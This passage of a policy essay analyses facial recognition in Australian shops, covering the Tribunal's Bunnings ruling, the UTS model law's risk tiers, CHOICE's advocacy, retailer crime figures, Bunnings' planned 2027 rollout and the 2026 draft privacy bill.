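Refund fraud is unlawful, so Kmart could try to use the same exception that Bunnings later won on, but it would have difficulty showing that facial recognition was necessary. The fraud happens at a counter, where an employee can ask for a receipt or refuse the refund. An employee facing someone with an axe has fewer options. The benefit is also smaller, since a fraudulent refund doesn't injure anyone. These differences make it hard for Kmart to justify scanning everyone who enters the store.

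The Tribunal's decision makes Kmart's position somewhat better than it was in August 2025, because retailers can now rely on a more generous reading of "reasonable belief". According to Cooper, Bunnings' enrolment database included people suspected of refund fraud, and the Tribunal still approved the system. But the Tribunal gave so much weight to violence, and to the layout and stock of Bunnings' stores, that Kmart would probably still lose. It isn't clear whether Kmart has sought a review.

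### How the rulings bear on Kemp's arguments

Kemp doesn't appear to have commented publicly on any of these rulings, but some of her general arguments about privacy bear on them.

Kemp's 2022 article on anonymity dealt with firms that call data anonymous and may therefore believe that privacy law doesn't apply to it. Bunnings didn't claim quite that, but its argument about vectors would have had a similar effect. The Tribunal's rejection of that argument supports her concern that firms can describe data about people in ways that make it sound as if it isn't about them.

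The findings on notice fit Kemp's argument that customers can't choose between firms based on privacy if they can't see what the firms do. The Bunnings case did not address her further claim that hidden data practices damage competition, because it concerned compliance with the Privacy Act, not whether Bunnings gained an advantage over other hardware stores.

Kemp has long doubted that consent protects people, and she would prefer a legal test of whether a data practice is fair and reasonable. The Tribunal's decision to let Bunnings scan faces without consent doesn't contradict this view, since the Tribunal weighed the benefits of the practice against the intrusion. But Kind had weighed the same things and come to the opposite conclusion. Replacing consent with a fairness test would therefore not have settled the case, because the hard part was deciding how much a brief, secret scan of several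 hundred thousand people should count against the safety of staff.

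## Does Australia need a law written for facial recognition?

In her known calls for new law, Kemp addresses the Privacy Act as a whole and does not ask for a separate law on facial recognition or for limits on particular uses of it.

In February 2023 the federal government's review of the Act produced a report, which Kemp discussed that year in a Conversation article, *Proposed privacy reforms could help Australia play catch up with other nations*. She agreed that consumers are "saddled with too much of the responsibility" for managing how organisations use their data, when they lack the information, resources, expertise and control to do it. The report proposed the "fair and reasonable" test that Kemp favours. Organisations would have to consider what a reasonable person would expect and, where the data is a child's, whether the handling is in the child's best interests. The requirement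 about children could matter to shops, because their cameras scan children too.

The government introduced its first reform bill in 2024. Kemp wrote in *Long-overdue Australian privacy law reform is here* that the bill "fails to make most of the fundamental changes needed" to modernise the law. She was again commenting on privacy reform in general.

### The model law

The most developed proposal for a specific law comes from the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). *Facial Recognition Technology: Towards a model law* (Davis, Perry and Santow, 2022) was published in September 2022, three months after CHOICE's investigation. It outlines a law but does not draft a bill. The law would apply to governments and companies, and to both the firms that develop the software and the organisations that use it.

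There is no sign that Kemp has endorsed the proposal, and she isn't among the advisers and contributors thanked in it. Those thanked include Kate Bower of CHOICE and Angelene Falk, who was then the Information Commissioner. The expert group included a Microsoft policy director and a New South Wales police executive, so the proposal didn't come only from critics of the technology.

The model law classifies uses of facial recognition as base-level, elevated or high risk to human rights. Developers and users assign the risk level themselves in a written Facial Recognition Impact Assessment. The first part of the assessment covers what the system is for, whose faces it will capture, how risky it is and whether any limit on people's rights is justified. The second covers the system's known weaknesses, such as higher error rates for some groups, and what the organisation has done about them.

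Organisations would then register the assessment with the regulator, preferably the OAIC, which would publish it in a searchable database. The authors expected too many assessments for the regulator to check them all, but the regulator or any member of the public could challenge a rating. If this had been the law in 2022, CHOICE could have looked up which retailers were scanning faces instead of asking 25 of them and reading their privacy policies.

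The duties build up from one tier to the next:

- **Base-level.** The organisation must comply with the Privacy Act without the usual exemptions, such as the one for small businesses. It must give notice and get consent, and meet a new technical standard. Unlocking a banking app with your face might fall here.
- **Elevated.** The organisation must also train its staff and have a person review any decision with a significant effect on someone. It owes a duty of care to the people it scans, who can take action if it breaches that duty.
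- **High.** The use is banned, with three exceptions: genuine academic research, a special regime for police and security agencies, and uses that the regulator specifically authorises.

An organisation that broke these rules could face civil penalties.

### How it would treat a shop that scans everyone

An organisation reaches its overall rating by considering five factors. For a shop like Bunnings, they would probably come out as follows.

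| Factor | In a shop that scans every visitor | Likely minimum rating |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Anyone can walk in, as in a supermarket | Extreme |
| Function | The system compares each face with many stored ones | Significant |
| Accuracy | Depends on the software and the conditions in the store | Not fixed |
| Effect on people | Staff may turn someone away because of a match | Significant |
| Consent | Signs at the entrance, but some shoppers can't give or refuse consent beforehand | Significant |

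The overall rating is presumed to equal the worst single one, so a shop's location is enough to make its system high risk. A retailer could try to rebut this by pointing to its safeguards, and Bunnings had some good ones, including fast deletion and a manual check of every match. A retailer whose rebuttal failed would need the regulator's authorisation. It couldn't use the police exception, because Davis, Perry and Santow rule that out for companies trying to prevent losses in their stores.

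Even an authorised shop might struggle to comply with the model law, because a high-risk system must still meet the base-level duties, which include letting people refuse the scan. A man banned for threatening staff with a hammer would refuse, and the enrolment database would then be useless. The model law excuses an organisation from offering another way in if facial recognition is the "sole practical means" of deciding whom to admit, and it waives consent in rare cases, but its examples come from policing and national security. Read literally, it comes close to banning this kind of face matching in shops. Anyone turning the outline into a bill would have to decide whether that was the intention.

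The model law would apparently also remove the exception on which Bunnings won its appeal, because it overrides the Privacy Act's exceptions for anyone using facial recognition.

The model law would also change who decides whether facial recognition can be used. At present a retailer decides for itself that scanning is necessary, turns on the cameras and defends itself if the regulator investigates. For Bunnings, almost six years passed between the first scan and the regulator's determination. Under the model law, a high-risk user would need permission first, which seems to me its biggest advantage.

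Courts could then review the regulator's rulings in disputes only for errors of law, whereas the Tribunal looked at the Bunnings facts afresh. Under such a rule, Kind's view of those facts would probably have stood. Retailers could fairly object to giving one office so much power.

### CHOICE's case for a specific law

When CHOICE published its 2022 investigation, it was already asking for clearer and stronger rules, whether or not the three chains had broken the existing ones. Crikey reported the next day that academics and digital privacy groups wanted to go further and ban the technology until proper regulation was in place.

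CHOICE endorsed the model law when it came out. Bower said a dedicated law "would make it clear exactly what is and isn't allowed". In CHOICE's *Push for new law to regulate facial recognition technology in Australia*, she added that this would help businesses as well as shoppers. In the same piece, Edward Santow, who co-wrote the model law, compared Australian privacy law to Swiss cheese. His co-author Nicholas Davis told UTS that the gaps had caused "a kind of regulatory market failure". He said many respected companies had stopped offering facial recognition, which left the market to firms that didn't have to focus on people's rights.

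The argument that a specific law would give retailers certainty was stronger in 2022, when no Australian ruling dealt with a shop scanning faces for security. Now there are two determinations, a Tribunal decision and detailed guidance. But the Commissioner and the Tribunal gave opposite answers about the same stores, so a retailer still can't be sure whether its own use would be lawful. The model law would make the procedure certain, but it wouldn't entirely remove that doubt, because it also depends on whether a use is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate".

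CHOICE also cited its survey, in which 76% of respondents agreed that "regulation is needed to protect consumers from harms" caused by facial recognition in shops. This is weak evidence for a law specific to facial recognition. The statement presupposes harm, and someone who thinks the Privacy Act already protects consumers well enough could also agree with it.

### Can the existing Act cope?

Kind has defended the Act's technology-neutral wording. According to the privacy consultancy IIS Partners, she has also argued that many of its terms are flexible and that a "purposive interpretation" can keep them up to date. Her examples were the requirements that collection be "reasonably necessary" and be done by "lawful and fair means". She thought these came close to the proposed fair and reasonable test.

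General wording has advantages. A law written around faces might not cover a system that recognises people by their walk, and Davis, Perry and Santow themselves want their principles extended to gait, voice and other biometrics. The Act also applied to Bunnings and Kmart without amendment. But flexible terms can be interpreted in different ways, as the Bunnings appeal showed. Kind's argument is also about how to use the existing law, and she could make it while wanting a better one.

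### The retailers' figures

Retailers argue from violence and repeat offending. Kelly (2026), in *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail*, reported these figures from the Australian Retail Council, the industry's peak body:

- Retailers recorded about 800,000 crime incidents across Australia in 2024.
- One in five involved threats, aggression, intimidation, harassment or other serious behaviour, which would be about 160,000.
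- Ten per cent of offenders caused around 60% of incidents.
- Repeat offenders were up to four times more likely to be violent.

If the third figure is right, it is a good reason to want an enrolment database, which is most useful when a few people cause most of the trouble. But it is also the hardest figure to measure, because shops often don't know who committed each offence. An unidentified thief who came back ten times could be counted as ten people, or not appear in the figures at all.

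The council also commissioned a poll in which 81% of people supported using the technology to identify someone who had threatened staff with a weapon, and 80% supported it for someone who had physically assaulted staff or customers. This doesn't contradict CHOICE's survey, because people can want regulation and also want shops to recognise violent offenders. As reported, the questions were about identifying the offender, not about scanning everyone else to find them, and didn't cover shoplifting or refund fraud.

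The council was responding to a Western Australian police trial of live facial recognition, which it called an encouraging step. The state government said police would use the technology openly and in public places. A police trial can show whether the software finds the right people in a crowd, but it isn't much of a guide to whether shops should run their own systems, since police have different powers and answer to different bodies.

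All this supports letting some shops use facial recognition, but it isn't an argument against a dedicated law. Such a law could let shops use the technology to identify violent repeat offenders, and spare the next retailer a four-year dispute.

### What shops are doing now

In July 2026 the OAIC updated its retail guidance to reflect the Tribunal's decision. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* describes the decision as confirming "a high bar" for using the technology. Guidance sets out how the regulator reads the Act, but it can't add a duty to the Act or require anyone to ask permission.

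Two months later, the Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) reported that facial recognition trials by Coles and Woolworths had prompted warnings about privacy and mistaken identity. Shoppers in CHOICE's 2022 survey had wrongly suspected both chains of using it. Its use in supermarkets matters more because most people can put off buying a drill but not food. A false match would be serious in a small town with only one supermarket.

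Bunnings announced its own plan to use facial recognition in Australia on 1 December 2026. It already uses the technology in New Zealand, where 32 North Island stores had it in June, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). The Australian rollout will start in South Australia in February 2027 and reach Victoria from the middle of the year, then the other states and territories. Information Age reports that most of Bunnings' Australian stores will eventually have it.

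Bunnings says that when a person doesn't match, it will permanently delete their image and faceprint within two seconds. The earlier system took about four milliseconds on average, which isn't directly comparable with a two-second maximum, and two seconds is still very short. But the Tribunal ruled on the old system in 62 or 63 stores, and Bunnings will need to justify the new one across a much larger network.

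To support the plan, Bunnings cites 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26, or about 22 a day. That is a lot for staff to put up with. But the total doesn't separate shouted insults from assaults, or show how many events involved people the company already knew.

The OAIC told Information Age that Bunnings had informed it of the rollout, but that the regulator had no part in "endorsing or approving" the plans. Under the present Act, Bunnings doesn't need the OAIC's approval.

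Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch said there were no responsible uses of facial recognition in public places, a stricter position than the model law's. He also warned that employers could use the system on their own staff, for example to track toilet breaks. John Pane, who chairs Electronic Frontiers Australia, argued, as CHOICE had in 2022, that ordinary cameras do effectively the same job. His better objection is that the system treats every customer as a suspect until the software clears them.

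A week after the Tribunal's decision, Margarita Vladimirova warned in an article for Monash University that it might lead to widespread use of facial recognition in shops. Less than a year later, her prediction looks fair.

### The 2026 draft bill

According to the Human Technology Institute, the 2023 review report referred positively to the model law and supported, in principle, assessing the risks of facial recognition and other biometric technologies. LSJ notes that the government committed that year to new protections for facial recognition and to a fair and reasonable test. Neither was in force when the Tribunal decided the Bunnings case.

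On 31 August 2026 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, released a draft bill. It includes the fair and reasonable test and a right to ask organisations to erase personal information (Attorney-General's Department, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age*, 2026). Submissions closed on 18 September, and the department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) describes the bill as still "subject to further consideration by government". Kemp doesn't appear to have commented publicly on this draft, although she has long supported the test at its centre.

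IIS Partners points out that the new test would replace APPs 3, 4 and 6 and that the bill would substantially rewrite APP 5. APP 3 contains the consent rule at the centre of the Bunnings case, so the Tribunal's decision may not guide retailers for long. The consultancy hasn't yet decided whether the new framework would protect people more or less than the old one. The draft would also require consent to be unambiguous, which would make it even harder for a shop to infer consent from someone walking past a sign.

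The Human Technology Institute, which proposed the model law, responded to the draft in *Privacy reform welcome but surveillance gaps remain* (2026). Santow welcomed the draft's fair and reasonable test as an answer to the "fiction" that ticking a box lets a company do almost anything with someone's data. But the institute said the law still doesn't make clear how organisations should and shouldn't use facial recognition, which leaves police, employers and businesses largely to decide for themselves. It also criticised the remaining exemptions for small businesses and employers.

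The institute is probably right that a general test isn't enough. A retailer applying the new test would start by judging its own system, much as Bunnings did in 2018, and the public might again find out years later. Parliament could fix this without a separate statute. Davis, Perry and Santow thought the simplest way to enact their model law was to add a division to the Privacy Act. Parliament could adopt just the part that matters most for shops, a public assessment and the regulator's approval before the cameras go on.
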